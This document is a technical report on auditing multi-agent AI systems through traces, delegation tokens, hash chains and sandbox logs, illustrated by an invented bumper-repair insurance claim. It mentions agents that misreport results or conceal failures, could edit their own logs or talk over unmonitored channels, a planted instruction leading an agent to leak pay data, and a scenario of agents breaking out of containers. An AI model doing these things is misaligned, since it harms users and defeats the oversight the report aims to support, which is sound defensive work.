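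By default, software that follows the conventions doesn't record instructions, inputs or outputs. OpenTelemetry explains that this text is often large and sensitive, and that storing it can be costly or conflict with regulations. An operator can choose to put the text on the spans. For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing it elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting only a reference on the span. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in.

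With the default settings, the estimator's trace would therefore contain a call to `part_price` at 10:02:11 and no error. It would not contain the argument or the words "with parking sensors", so the assessor's question would remain unanswered. A firm that wants to use its traces as evidence has to turn on content recording before anything goes wrong.

Sampling can also remove spans. Busy services often keep only a fraction of their traces, which is enough to measure average speed but leaves most jobs without a record. OpenTelemetry recommends that software which uploads text to separate storage do so even if sampling drops the span, so a firm could have the text of a message but no span to connect it with a job.

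### Comparing a run with earlier runs

A firm that has thousands of traces can calculate how unusual a new one is. A simple method counts how often each action followed each other action in past runs and treats these shares as probabilities. The score of a new run is its negative log-probability:

S = −Σ ln P(aᵢ | aᵢ₋₁)

Here aᵢ is the i-th action and P is the share of past cases in which that action followed the previous one. An action adds almost nothing to the score if it was likely to come next, but a lot if it rarely does.

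Suppose the estimator inspects a car by calling a tool that examines photographs, and normally calls it twice. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Probability | Usual run | Run with one inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price lookup after the request | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| First inspection after the lookup | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Second inspection after the first | 0.96 | 0.041 | |
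| Quote after the second inspection | 0.98 | 0.020 | |
| Quote after the first inspection | 0.02 | | 3.912 |
| **Score** | | **0.22** | **4.07** |

The scores correspond to probabilities of about 80% and 1.7%. Long runs score higher because they have more steps, and dividing by the number of steps corrects for this. But the average can hide a single odd step. In a run of 200 steps, the missing inspection would add only 0.02 to the average. The firm could instead raise an alarm whenever any step scores above, say, 3.5.

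This rule raises false alarms on new tasks. If the insurer starts sending windscreen claims, the estimator may have to call a camera-calibration tool it has never used. The estimated probability of that call is zero, so its score is infinite. A common fix is to add one imaginary case for every possible action. With 1,000 past lookups and ten possible next actions, the calibration call then gets a probability of 1/1,010 and a score of 6.9. This correct call still scores far higher than the missing inspection, which may be an error.

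A new model version can have the same effect on old tasks. Say the old version repeated the price lookup in 1% of runs, which gives that step a score of 4.6, and the new version repeats it in 60% of runs to check the figure. At 1,000 quotes a day, the firm would get about 600 false alarms a day.

Separate baselines for each type of task and model version reduce these alarms, and the firm can use the model field on the spans to tell the versions apart. But a new baseline takes time to build. If an action hasn't occurred in the first 300 runs, the firm can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 1%. Updating the baseline continuously shortens the wait, but a harmful habit that grows slowly will then become part of the baseline.

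The score's larger weakness is that it ignores content. The bumper claim could have had the usual four steps and a score of 0.22. In *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how firms run and repair agents, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional log-based anomaly detection can't find failures specific to agents, such as a flawed plan. They add that an agent can finish a task without any visible abnormality and still have failed at it.

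### Finding a fault in a trace

Researchers can test whether traces are good enough for diagnosis by introducing a known fault and asking a person or model to find it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with AgentChaosBench, a benchmark built from five systems whose agents use A2A to delegate work and MCP to call tools. The systems write database queries, books, social media posts and web pages, and assess job applicants. All the agents ran the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, at temperature zero.

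Zhang and colleagues placed small programs between each agent and its tools, model, guardrails and fellow agents. These programs could delay a reply, alter it, send a task to the wrong agent or overrule a guardrail. Ten types of fault and five inputs per system produced 250 faulty runs, alongside 25 clean ones. They then removed all signs of the injected faults from the traces and gave the traces to five language models, which had to identify the type of fault and the component responsible.

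The median trace was about 108,000 tokens long, so most of the tests used a version with one line per span. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault first in 24.8% of faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It did no better with the full traces (21.6%), which cost 8.6 times as much. Its first guess at the component was right in 31% of cases, and both the type and the component were right in 22%.

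The results differ greatly between faults. The table shows in how many of 25 runs the right answer was among a model's first three guesses. The last row shows how many clean runs the model recognised as clean.

| Fault | Evidence in the trace | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | Error status | 25 | 24 |
| A2A timeout | Timeout error | 20 | 23 |
| Slow tool | Delay of 15 seconds | 9 | 11 |
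| Repeated tool call | Three or more identical calls | 6 | 2 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | Unexpected recipient | 3 | 10 |
| Altered tool result | Plausible but wrong content | 5 | 4 |
| Guardrail overruled | A "pass" verdict | 1 | 1 |
| No fault | | 24 | 22 |

The altered tool result is the closest match to the bumper claim, and both models usually missed it. A few lines of code could count the repeated calls, however. Zhang and colleagues had confirmed that every one of those traces contained at least three identical tool calls, and the short version listed the number of repeats in a column. They left rule-based detectors to future work, so the low overall scores measure how well general-purpose models read traces and understate how much the traces contain.

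The guardrail result is hard to interpret. The paper defines this fault as letting through a request that the guardrail should have blocked, but it also says the guardrail passed the same input in the clean run because the input was harmless. If so, overriding the guardrail didn't change its decision, and no one reading the trace could have found the fault.

Qwen3-14B included the right fault in its first three guesses 10.7 percentage points more often when it had a clean run of the same input for comparison. The gain was 55 points for oversized replies and 35 for slow tools, both of which differ from the clean run in a quantity the model can compare. With a clean run, the models did 5 to 15 points worse on altered tool results. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because few firms have a clean copy of a failed job and two correct runs can take different steps under ordinary sampling.

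DeepSeek-v4-pro also failed to recognise three of the 25 clean runs as clean. The sample is small, but the same rate on 1,000 sound quotes a day would mean 120 false alarms. When the researchers repeated the test, nearly half of the model's first guesses changed, although its overall accuracy stayed about the same. An auditor who uses such a model to choose where to look first should not treat its answer as a finding about who was at fault.

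Seyedghorban and colleagues also inject faults, but they measure the effects rather than how well anyone can find the cause. They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each of three conditions: no fault, a one-second delay in a model call, and a one-second delay in a message between agents. In a demonstration system with two agents, the delayed message added an average of 1.3 seconds to the job. In ChatDev, a larger system in which agents design, write and test software together, it added an average of 59 seconds, with a median of 6.6 seconds.

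They attribute the ChatDev figures to a small delay cascading through later steps. The gap between the mean and the median suggests that a few very long runs account for much of the effect. ChatDev's agents can also act differently from run to run without any fault, and the comparison doesn't separate this variation from the effect of the delay.

### From a trace to a graph

A trace covers one job, but the cause of a failure may lie in an earlier one. Suppose the estimator had saved "this insurer doesn't need a second inspection" to its memory after reading `msg-301`, then skipped the second inspection on another claim three weeks later. The later trace would contain a memory lookup and a quote, but not where the memory came from.

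*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph called Agent-BOM. BOM stands for bill of materials, a list of the parts in a product. The graph contains lasting things, such as models, instructions, tools and stored memories, as well as what happened in each run, including goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and results. Links record which item led to, used or changed another.

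An auditor starts from a suspicious item in the graph, follows the links back to its source and forward to its effects, and then tests the whole path against a rule. For the skipped inspection, the links lead back through the stored memory to `msg-301`, and forward to every other claim for which the estimator read that memory. The test is whether the claims agent had permission to waive inspections.

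Li and colleagues tested the method on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with GPT-5 as the model. They staged four attacks that together covered all ten risks on OWASP's list for agentic applications, and used the graph to reconstruct each attack's path. In one attack, a message from a planning agent was altered before it reached a second agent, which then passed the wrong task to a third. The audit found the change by comparing the planner's original goal with the text that arrived.

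These case studies report no detection or false-positive rates. The researchers both staged the attacks and wrote the rules, so the results show that the graph can represent such attacks, but not how often an auditor would find an unknown one. They also had to add recording points inside OpenClaw to capture how the agent assembled its context, and they warn that the graph will be incomplete if a framework records less. If the sender and receiver belonged to different firms, neither firm alone could make the comparison that exposed the altered message, because it requires both the sender's internal goal and the receiver's copy.

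### Messages or actions

Researchers disagree about whether an auditor should concentrate on what agents write to each other or on what they do. Actions are easier to verify. When the estimator calls the price tool, the parts firm has its own record of the call, whereas a message saying "I have checked the price" may be the only evidence of the check. Actions are also closer to the harm, since an insurer loses money when it makes a payment, not when an agent suggests one.

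One reason to record messages is that the same action can have opposite explanations. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file either because its user asked or because someone planted an instruction in a document it read. The record of the deletion is the same in both cases. Messages also come before the actions they prompt. `msg-301`, a suggestion to skip an inspection, was sent before anyone had examined the car, which left time to refuse. An agent that only writes messages can also cause harm by persuading another agent to act.

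In the experiments so far, actions have been better than text for detecting that something is wrong. Network activity exposed far more malicious tools than their answers did in the ShieldNet test, and votes revealed far more collusion than the discussion did in Mohsin and Rahman's committees. Both designs made problems harder to detect from the text, because the researchers had set up the tools and the colluding agents to look normal in it. The votes also came too late to prevent anything.

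Messages are often the only evidence of intent and authority, so counting actions cannot replace them. But even with both messages and tool calls in AgentChaosBench's traces, the models missed most faults that they could recognise only by knowing what should have happened. An auditor therefore also needs a statement of what the agent was supposed to do, such as a vehicle record or a list of permitted waivers. A firm with a limited budget would do best to log every action and keep the full text of messages that request, approve or waive one. How much combining messages and actions improves detection is unknown, because none of these tests ran the same detector on messages alone, actions alone and both.

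### Who writes the record

An action is easy to verify only if its record is reliable, and reliability depends on which program wrote the record. An agent's own summary of its work is the weakest evidence, because a language model composes it like any other text. Spans are better, since ordinary code writes them when a step runs. But that code usually runs in the agent's own process. It can miss steps that developers forgot to cover, and a crash can destroy spans still in memory. If the agent can run commands on the same machine, it may also be able to change the log.

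Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, argue that the platform beneath the agent should keep the trace and intercept every action, because the agent's own code can't guarantee either. They cite research in which agents under pressure misreported their results or concealed failures. The same principle applies in accounting, where the person who makes payments shouldn't be the only one who keeps the books. The paper is a position paper from IBM and doesn't measure how much more reliable such a trace would be.

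Sending each span immediately to a server where the agent can add entries but not edit them protects existing entries. New entries can still be inaccurate because the agent's process writes them. For accuracy, the firm needs records from programs the agent doesn't control, such as a gateway, the tool's server, the operating system or the model provider. These records cover less of what the agent does. Wang notes that a gateway misses planning and local tools.

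The two kinds of record are most useful together. If the estimator's trace has one call to `part_price` and the gateway has three, then either the process lost two spans or something made two calls outside the code that writes spans. The auditor can't tell which from the mismatch alone, but knows which tool to investigate and at what time the calls were made. In the bumper claim, the parts firm's record can confirm s4, the price lookup and its answer. Only the model provider might have an outside record of s5, the model call that dropped the parking sensors.

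## Joining the records of several vendors

Even if the insurer, the estimating firm and the parts firm each keep a perfect log of the bumper claim, they may be unable to explain the quote. To trace the job from the request to the price and back, an auditor has to join the three logs using a value that appears in all of them. The estimator's trace lacked such a value because the insurer's software had not passed on a trace identifier.

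### One trace across three firms

Suppose the insurer's software had passed one on. The usual format is W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. Its main field, `traceparent`, is one line of text, and mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* gives this example:

```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The first two characters are the version of the format. The next 32 identify the trace, and the 16 after that identify the span that sent the request. The final `01` means the sender may have recorded the trace, and `00` would mean it had not.

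The insurer's software picks the trace identifier at random, opens span i1 and sends both values with `msg-301`. The estimator's software copies the trace identifier into all six of its spans and records i1 as the parent of s1. When it calls the price tool, it sends the same trace identifier with s4 as the sending span. The parts firm then records s4 as the parent of its span p1. The trace identifier has 128 bits, so two firms choosing at random will practically never pick the same one.

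A month later, the auditor asks each firm for its lines with this trace identifier and puts every line under its parent:

```
Firm       Span  Parent  Time      Step
insurer    i1    none    10:02:08  sends msg-301; reply arrives 10:02:15
estimator  s1    i1      10:02:09  receives msg-301
estimator  s2    s1      10:02:09  refuses the waiver, allows the request
estimator  s3    s1      10:02:10  model asks for part_price
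estimator  s4    s1      10:02:11  calls part_price
parts      p1    s4      10:02:11  "Front bumper with parking sensors: EUR 940"
estimator  s5    s1      10:02:12  "Replace and paint front bumper. Total EUR 1,300."
estimator  s6    s1      10:02:14  sends task-52 with quote-1
```

The auditor now has the parts firm's own record of the answer beside the step that dropped the sensors.

A2A messages sent over the web can carry `traceparent` as an ordinary request header. MCP puts it in `_meta`, the tool call's field for extra data, which also works for servers that run as local programs and receive no web headers. Model Context Protocol's record of the change fixes the key names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Most keys in `_meta` start with a domain name, but according to the record, a variant such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` would break the connection between logs.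 `tracestate` holds data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` holds any other values that should travel with the job, such as the claim number. A firm should choose the `baggage` values carefully, because the claim number would also reach the parts firm if the estimator forwarded it.

The convention applies only when a firm decides to pass a trace on. mcp.directory's claim that OpenTelemetry can now follow MCP traffic from end to end without extra code is true only if every firm along the way forwards the fields and shares its log.

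Joining logs can be necessary even inside one company. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, describe an IBM system in which six agents answer questions about a company's computers. Five of the six record their model and tool calls with OpenTelemetry, each in its own log. To follow a request, somebody has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing the trace between agents over A2A would make it possible to follow a request directly.

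### Where the join breaks

The estimating firm may start a new trace when `msg-301` arrives, which W3C Trace Context allows. A firm has reason to do this for outside requests, because a stranger can put any value in the field and could send thousands of unrelated requests under one identifier. If it does, a search for the insurer's identifier finds only i1, and a search for the estimator's finds everything from s1 to p1 but none of the insurer's records.

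The auditor can repair this break with A2A's own identifiers if both firms logged `msg-301` and `task-52`. The link to the parts firm is harder to repair if the estimator's client sent no trace identifier there, because the lookup had request number 2, which many other lookups share. One lookup can also appear as two in the parts firm's log, because the client must resend the request under a new number if a response stream breaks (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A firm that wants its own traces can avoid most of this trouble by storing the incoming identifier next to the new one.

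Without shared identifiers, auditors have to rely on timestamps, which are accurate only if the clocks are. Suppose the estimator's clock is three seconds slow. Its log shows `msg-301` arriving at 10:02:06, two seconds before the insurer sent it. Parent links would still give the right order. Without them, the auditor would search the parts firm's log for the price lookup at 10:02:08 instead of 10:02:11, and if the firm was busy, would probably find another customer's lookup.

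A request and its reply put limits on the clock error. Let t₁ be the time at which the insurer sent the request and t₄ the time at which it received the reply, both on the insurer's clock. Let t₂ and t₃ be the times at which the estimator received the request and sent the reply, on the estimator's clock. No message arrives before its sender sends it, so the difference θ between the estimator's clock and the insurer's must satisfy:

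t₃ − t₄ ≤ θ ≤ t₂ − t₁

The four times are 8, 6, 11 and 15 seconds after 10:02, so the estimator's clock is between 2 and 4 seconds slow. If the request and the reply took equally long to arrive, it is exactly 3 seconds slow.

The estimating firm may also hand over only s1 and s6, the message it received and the one it sent. A2A's principle of opaque execution permits this. The parts firm's line then has a parent, s4, that is in nobody's log, so the auditor can at least see that a step is missing. This is nearly enough in the bumper claim. The parts firm's line mentions parking sensors and the quote doesn't, so the detail disappeared inside the estimating firm. But the insurer needs the cooperation of the parts firm, with which it may have no contract. If the estimator's client sent no trace identifier to the parts firm, the insurer might not even know the parts firm was involved.

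### What the protocols leave out

In a comparison at the University of York, Predoaia and colleagues assessed MCP and A2A against seven requirements, including observability. They found that neither protocol had an identifier for a whole job or any tracing of its own. They rated observability as partly met for both because developers could attach an outside tool, in this case Langfuse, which records traces of language-model applications.

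In their A2A version, the task and context identifiers stayed the same throughout the workflow, which let them reconstruct the full exchange of messages. This doesn't contradict the finding, because one team wrote all the agents and could choose to reuse the identifiers. Separate firms would have to agree to do so.

They last consulted the specifications on 25 July 2026, three days before the new version of MCP was released. The naming convention in that version narrows the finding for MCP but doesn't overturn it. The protocol still doesn't require anyone to pass a trace on, and one job can span several traces. If the insurer asks for a revised quote the next day, its software will probably start a second trace, and nothing in `traceparent` connects it to the first.

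*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* defines audit support more strictly, as a tamper-evident log from which someone can deterministically reconstruct a decision. It counts only what a specification defines. By this measure, A2A and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) have no audit support, and MCP has partial support. MCP's rating was based on its session state and its structured replies to tool calls. MCP's July version removed sessions, so only the structured replies still support the rating.

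An auditor cannot reconstruct an exchange deterministically by running the agents again, because their wording varies between runs. The auditor can replay the stored messages but cannot reproduce the choices that led to them.

A2A's optional Traceability extension adds correlation identifiers, which are shared values that a tracing tool can use to match records from different agents. If the insurer and the estimating firm both adopted the extension, it could link their records. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, which examined A2A 1.0.1, the extension defines neither a tamper-evident log nor a way to replay events.

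### Which delegation an action belonged to

Even a complete trace may not show on whose authority an agent acted. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, treat a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. One delegation can produce many traces, for example when an agent retries a step, and one trace can contain actions under several delegations. Citing a proof from that paper, Sharma and Shah (2026) warn in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposal for a common architecture for agents, that a trace can contain every call and still not show which calls belonged to which delegation.

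Suppose two people at the insurer have given work to the claims agent. Anna handles the bumper claim and has allowed the agent to waive second inspections on small repairs. Ben is checking the same customer for fraud, wants an independent quote and has not allowed any waivers. The first column below shows the agent's log, and the other two show two histories that could have produced it.

| Logged action | Case A | Case B |
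|---|---|---|
| 10:01:50, opens claim C-8841 | For Anna | For Anna |
| 10:01:58, opens the customer's earlier claims | For Ben | For Anna |
| 10:02:08, sends `msg-301`, which suggests a waiver | For Anna | For Ben |

The agent had permission to suggest the waiver in case A but not in case B. Both cases produce the same log, including the timestamps, so the auditor cannot determine from the log which case occurred.

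The general proof is short. Let E be the logged events with all their details, C the links between causes and effects, and D the assignment of events to delegations. An ordinary log is then a function that discards D:

F(E, C, D) = (E, C)

Two different assignments D and D′ produce the same log, so an auditor cannot determine the assignment from the log. With two delegations, n events have 2ⁿ possible assignments, or 8 for the three events above and more than a million for 20.

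This is close to a tautology, since the proof assumes that the log doesn't record the delegation. In practice, it is useful as a warning not to treat a trace, a session or a time window as a delegation. Other evidence can still make one assignment much more likely than another. If Ben's instructions never mentioned a new quote, `msg-301` was probably sent for Anna. One of Mishra and Sharad's examples is meant to show that grouping six actions by trace and by tool gives different results, but both groupings put the same three actions under the first delegation. The general proof doesn't depend on this example.

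To remove the ambiguity, the log needs a delegation identifier on every action and an entry for every delegation. The entry names the person who granted the delegation, the agent that received it and the parent delegation, if there is one. In the example, `msg-301` would then carry the identifier of either Anna's delegation or Ben's. When the claims agent passes work to the estimator, that new delegation gets its own identifier, and its parent is the delegation the claims agent was working under. A search for Anna's delegation and its descendants therefore also finds what the estimator did for her.

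Mishra and Sharad argue that a session or task number isn't enough to join the vendors' records, because one delegation may involve many sessions and a flat number doesn't record a parent. A free-text `delegation_id` isn't enough either if any program can write any value into it. In their design, a gateway creates the identifiers and ties each one to an authenticated person or service. If an action arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks it as unbound, so an auditor can distinguish an action that nobody delegated from one with an incomplete record.

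In a small test with about 70,000 events, the extra fields added 247 bytes per event and delayed 95% of tool calls by less than 0.3 milliseconds. The accuracy tests are less informative because the gateway that wrote the identifiers also supplied the correct answers, so the method was certain to score perfectly on every action that passed through the gateway. Actions that bypass the gateway get no identifier.

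A delegation identifier also doesn't establish what the person wanted. Mishra and Sharad describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales figures, then opens a table of employees' pay and posts details in a widely read chat channel. All these actions have the same delegation identifier, so an auditor can easily find them and notice that the agent went far beyond sales data. If planted instructions in a document caused this, the log would still attribute the actions to the user.

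### Agent identifiers and signed delegations

When a delegation crosses company boundaries, the receiver must also be able to check it. The estimating firm needs to know which agent is asking and whether the insurer granted the authority.

An agent's name doesn't reliably identify it, since any client can enter any name in `clientInfo`. A persistent identifier stays with an agent when its owner changes the model, the instructions or the network address, and a directory links the identifier to an owner and credentials. One example is Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which Scalzi (2026) describes in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* as a directory identity with owners, sign-in logs and risk scoring. If the firm runs fifty copies of the claims agent at once, the log needs to identify the running copy as well as the agent's version. Mishra and Sharad's design therefore records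 the agent and the copy separately.

A signed delegation token is a statement of authority that the grantor signs with a private key. An invented one for the bumper claim might contain:

```json
{
  "id": "D-71",
  "parent": null,
  "from": "insurer/claims-handler-12",
  "to": "insurer/claims-agent",
  "claim": "C-8841",
  "may": ["request_quote", "look_up_price"],
  "expires": "2026-09-30T18:00:00Z",
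  "signature": "(made with the claims handler's key)"
}
```

The claims agent can then sign a second token, D-72, which names D-71 as its parent and allows the estimator to look up prices for this claim. Before the parts firm answers, it can check the whole chain:

- Both signatures are valid, and the claims agent that received D-71 is the one that signed D-72.
- D-72 permits nothing that D-71 doesn't, and it expires no later.
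- The agent now asking for a price is the one named in D-72.

Sharma and Shah build the second check into their architecture as a rule that an agent can never pass on more authority than it received. They also want each delegation to have an expiry date and a way for the grantor to revoke it. Revocation is awkward between firms, because the parts firm has to ask the insurer whether D-71 is still valid or accept that its information may be out of date.

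D-71 doesn't permit a waiver. If it was the claims agent's only delegation, the suggestion in `msg-301` went beyond the agent's authority, and an auditor can establish this without interviewing anyone at the insurer. The token proves only that somebody with the claims handler's key made this grant. It doesn't prove that company rules allowed the handler to make it. It also doesn't prove that a particular action relied on the grant, so the log entry for each action still has to name the token.

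### Hash chains and signed receipts

An auditor who joins the logs a month later has to trust that no firm has edited its own. The estimating firm has a motive to edit its log, because it may have to refund €550.

A hash chain makes such edits detectable. For each new log entry eᵢ, the software computes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on the previous one and therefore on every earlier entry. The hashes in this example are invented and cut to four characters. The last column covers the case where someone has deleted the words "with parking sensors" from the second entry.

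| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Received `msg-301` | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Price tool returned "Front bumper with parking sensors: EUR 940" | b04d | 19fa |
| Sent `quote-1` | e8a2 | 5d33 |

The edit changes the second hash and every later one, but the firm can recompute them all to produce another valid chain. To detect the edit, someone outside the firm has to hold a hash computed before it. If the estimating firm had sent `e8a2` to the insurer right after the quote, the insurer could later recompute the chain from the log, get `5d33` instead, and know that somebody had changed an entry.

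A match proves that the entries and their order haven't changed since the firm sent the hash, but not that the entries are true or the log is complete. If the estimator's software logged "second inspection completed" after only one inspection, the chain preserves the false entry. A step that the software never logged has no hash. Cutting off the end of a chain leaves a shorter valid chain, so the firm has to hand over new hashes regularly. The firm could also keep two chains and give the insurer hashes from one and a regulator hashes from the other. They would discover this only by comparing the hashes they had received.

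With a small change, the estimating firm can commit to its internal steps without revealing them. For each entry it picks a random number rᵢ, computes cᵢ = H(rᵢ, eᵢ) and builds the chain from these values instead of the entries:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

In a dispute over the price, the firm reveals the second entry with its random number and supplies only the c values of the others. The insurer can confirm that this entry was in the log when the firm sent the last hash, but learns only the number of the other steps. The random numbers stop the insurer from guessing the text of a short entry and checking the guess. This would allow an audit while preserving some of A2A's opacity, though the firm still chooses which steps to log.

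A signed receipt protects a message between two firms. The insurer signs `msg-301` together with a sequence number and the time. The estimating firm checks the signature, signs the same content and returns it, and both firms store the copy with both signatures. Neither can then change the text undetected or deny having sent or received it, unless it claims that someone stole its key. If only the insurer signed, the estimating firm could claim that the message never arrived.

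The estimating firm and the parts firm could do the same for the price lookup. The auditor could then use the two sets of receipts to show, without the estimator's internal log, that the estimator received a price for a bumper "with parking sensors" and sent a quote that omitted those words. But the receipts wouldn't show whether the parts firm had supplied the right price.

Receipts can also be incomplete. A receiver can read a message and refuse to sign, so a missing receipt doesn't prove that the message never arrived. Numbering the receipts in sequence helps if only one firm deletes a record. If the insurer has receipts 1, 2 and 4, the auditor can ask both firms for number 3. But a message sent through another channel leaves no gap in the numbering, whether the two firms agreed to use that channel or an agent found it on its own.

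Firms that want hash chains or receipts have to arrange them privately. Among the five protocols in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, only ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, has a tamper-evident history. The history is tamper-evident because it is on a blockchain, not because it was designed for audits. The history covers agents' identities, ratings and validations, but not the messages they send each other.

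### One vendor's control plane

A company can avoid much of the work of joining records if all its agents report to one system. Microsoft sells such a system, Agent 365, which became generally available on 1 May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). It keeps a registry of a company's agents and collects records of their activity, and the security software Microsoft Defender searches those records for threats.

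Which agents it covers depends on where they come from:

| Agent | Condition for inclusion |
|---|---|
| Built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Foundry or Agent Builder | Automatic |
| Built with other tools | A developer connects it with the Agent 365 SDK, a software kit |
| Hosted on Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce or Databricks | An administrator connects the platform to the registry (in preview) |
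| Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI or the GitHub Copilot app on a company device | An administrator turns on Defender's protection for local agents (in preview) |

Listing an agent in the registry doesn't record what the agent does. Microsoft's instructions require developers to add an observability component, built on OpenTelemetry, so that administrators and Defender can monitor an agent's activity. The registry can import lists of agents from other companies' platforms and pass on whatever management actions each platform supports. Microsoft notes that Defender's capabilities vary by platform. LevelBlue's *Connecting Custom Agents to Microsoft Agent 365 with the SDK [Part 2]* includes custom agents on Azure, Microsoft's own cloud, among those that may need the SDK, so running on Azure doesn't guarantee that an agent appears in Microsoft's registry.

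Defender collects data from local coding agents through interfaces their makers provide. For an agent without such an interface, it can inspect network requests instead, as Scalzi explains. It can also block risky tool calls while an agent works, but Microsoft promises this protection only for tools registered with Agent 365, so an unregistered price tool at another firm would not be covered.

Since 1 July 2026, companies have also needed an Agent 365 licence to keep the security functions for agents built with Copilot Studio and Foundry. Microsoft warned that existing Agent 365 blocking rules would stop working that day until administrators defined them again. An auditor investigating an incident from July should therefore check whether administrators had redefined the rules before concluding that Defender had allowed an action.

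If the insurer used Agent 365, it could have the claims agent's full trace in one place. But the estimator belongs to another company, and none of the routes in the table would give the insurer the estimator's internal steps. Scalzi describes Agent 365 as the control plane for agents in a company's own tenant (its separate account with Microsoft). If the estimating firm also used Agent 365, its records would be in its own tenant, and the two firms would still have to join their logs. They would also have to do this quickly, because Microsoft says Defender keeps traces, inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, and the assessor noticed the parking sensors a month after the quote.

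## What sandboxes record and what they miss

Firms can look for problems before their agents exchange messages with other firms' agents. The estimating firm might test a new version of its estimator in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited outside access, and have it quote for a hundred old claims. The firm runs every machine in the test, so it doesn't have to ask another company for logs. But most sandboxes keep a separate record for each agent, and a message between two agents may not be recognisable as a message in either record.

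### What a sandbox isolates and logs

Usually only part of an agent runs inside the sandbox. The language model runs on its provider's servers. A program called a harness sends the model its task, runs the model's commands inside the sandbox, and returns the output to the model. The harness also writes the transcript, an ordered record of what the model received, wrote and did.

The sandbox separates the agent's programs from other programs on the machine. A container gives them their own view of the system, but all containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel still hasn't reached the host. The sandbox also has its own files, which the operator can delete after the run. The operator can cut the sandbox's network connection, limit it to a short list of addresses, or allow full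 internet access.

Programs must use system calls to the kernel to start other programs, open files and make connections. A recorder at the kernel level can log these actions without help from the agent's code. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines), uses two such recorders. Falco raises alerts on unexpected command shells, connections and file changes. Tetragon can also stop a process, for example one that tries to open a credential the sandbox shouldn't contain.

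An invented log from the estimator's test might look like this:

```
10:02:11  process  price_lookup started
10:02:11  file     read claim.json
10:02:12  network  package server, allowed
10:02:13  file     wrote quote.txt
10:02:14  network  unknown address, refused
```

The refused connection is an obvious lead, but the connection to the package server could also matter. The operator has allowed it, and agents install software libraries from that server. If they can also leave something there for other agents to read, the same log line could record either a download or a message.

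### What current tools cover

Someone choosing a tool for multi-vendor tests needs to know whether it can run several agents together, use several vendors' models, capture messages, cover the services that agents share, and put everything on one timeline. The table compares three approaches. Inspect is an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *MAS-Lab* (2026) describes a framework for validating groups of agents. The third approach is the Kubernetes design from *Containing the Autonomous Operator*.

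| Tool | Several agents | Several vendors' models | Message capture | Shared services | Common timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Yes, within a run | Yes | Model calls, tool calls and sandbox commands | Several containers can share a run; traffic between them needs its own recorder | One per run |
| MAS-Lab | Yes | Backends can be swapped | Interactions that pass through its runtime | Recorded when they take part in a traced step | Yes, through shared identifiers |
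| Kubernetes design | Yes, in separate containers | Independent of the model | System calls and gateway decisions, not necessarily the text | Requests to Kubernetes itself; other services need their own logs | Only after someone joins the logs |

In Inspect, a run is one attempt at one test item. An operator who starts 1,000 runs gets 1,000 transcripts, with nothing to connect an event in one to an event in another. This suits the usual purpose of such tests, measuring how often a model succeeds. The statistics depend on the runs being independent, so nobody expects messages between them.

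MAS-Lab comes closer to what an auditor needs. Each step in its runtime produces an event that lists the interaction, the components involved, the policies applied and the outcome. Shared identifiers link the events of different agents. If an expected tool call is missing, the auditor can look up the policy decision that prevented it instead of guessing from a gap in the log. Testers can also replay a run or inject a fault, and the events in the resulting trace keep the same meaning. However, agents that communicated outside the runtime would leave no such events.

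Buyers should ask the same questions about newer products, such as Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform from September 2026, and ask in particular about unplanned routes between agents.

These gaps are common in agent logging generally. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that existing methods record an agent's local activity extensively but its interactions with other agents less consistently. Many methods don't record messages and delegations, though some do.

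### How the logs of a group fragment

A sandbox is built around one agent, but the risks specific to a group lie in the links between agents. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, one for each pair, so 45 agents have 990. An operator could block every direct connection, and all 990 pairs could still communicate through a shared server that every agent can read from and write to.

A scenario from March 2026 illustrates what this does to an investigation. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe 45 agents on five machines, nine on each. Each agent has its own log file, and each machine keeps its own kernel log. An attack then passes through five of the agents:

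| Time | Machine | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:30:00 | 1 | Agent A gathers information about its container |
| 14:31:00 | 2 | Agent B connects to the attacker's server |
| 14:32:20 | 3 | Agent C tries to break out, and the kernel refuses |
| 14:33:00 | 4 | Agent D breaks out of its container |
| 14:34:00 | 5 | Agent E reads files belonging to other containers |

Only the refusal on machine 3 raises an alert. An analyst who reads that machine's logs finds one failed attempt, closes the case, and misses the successful breakout on machine 4.

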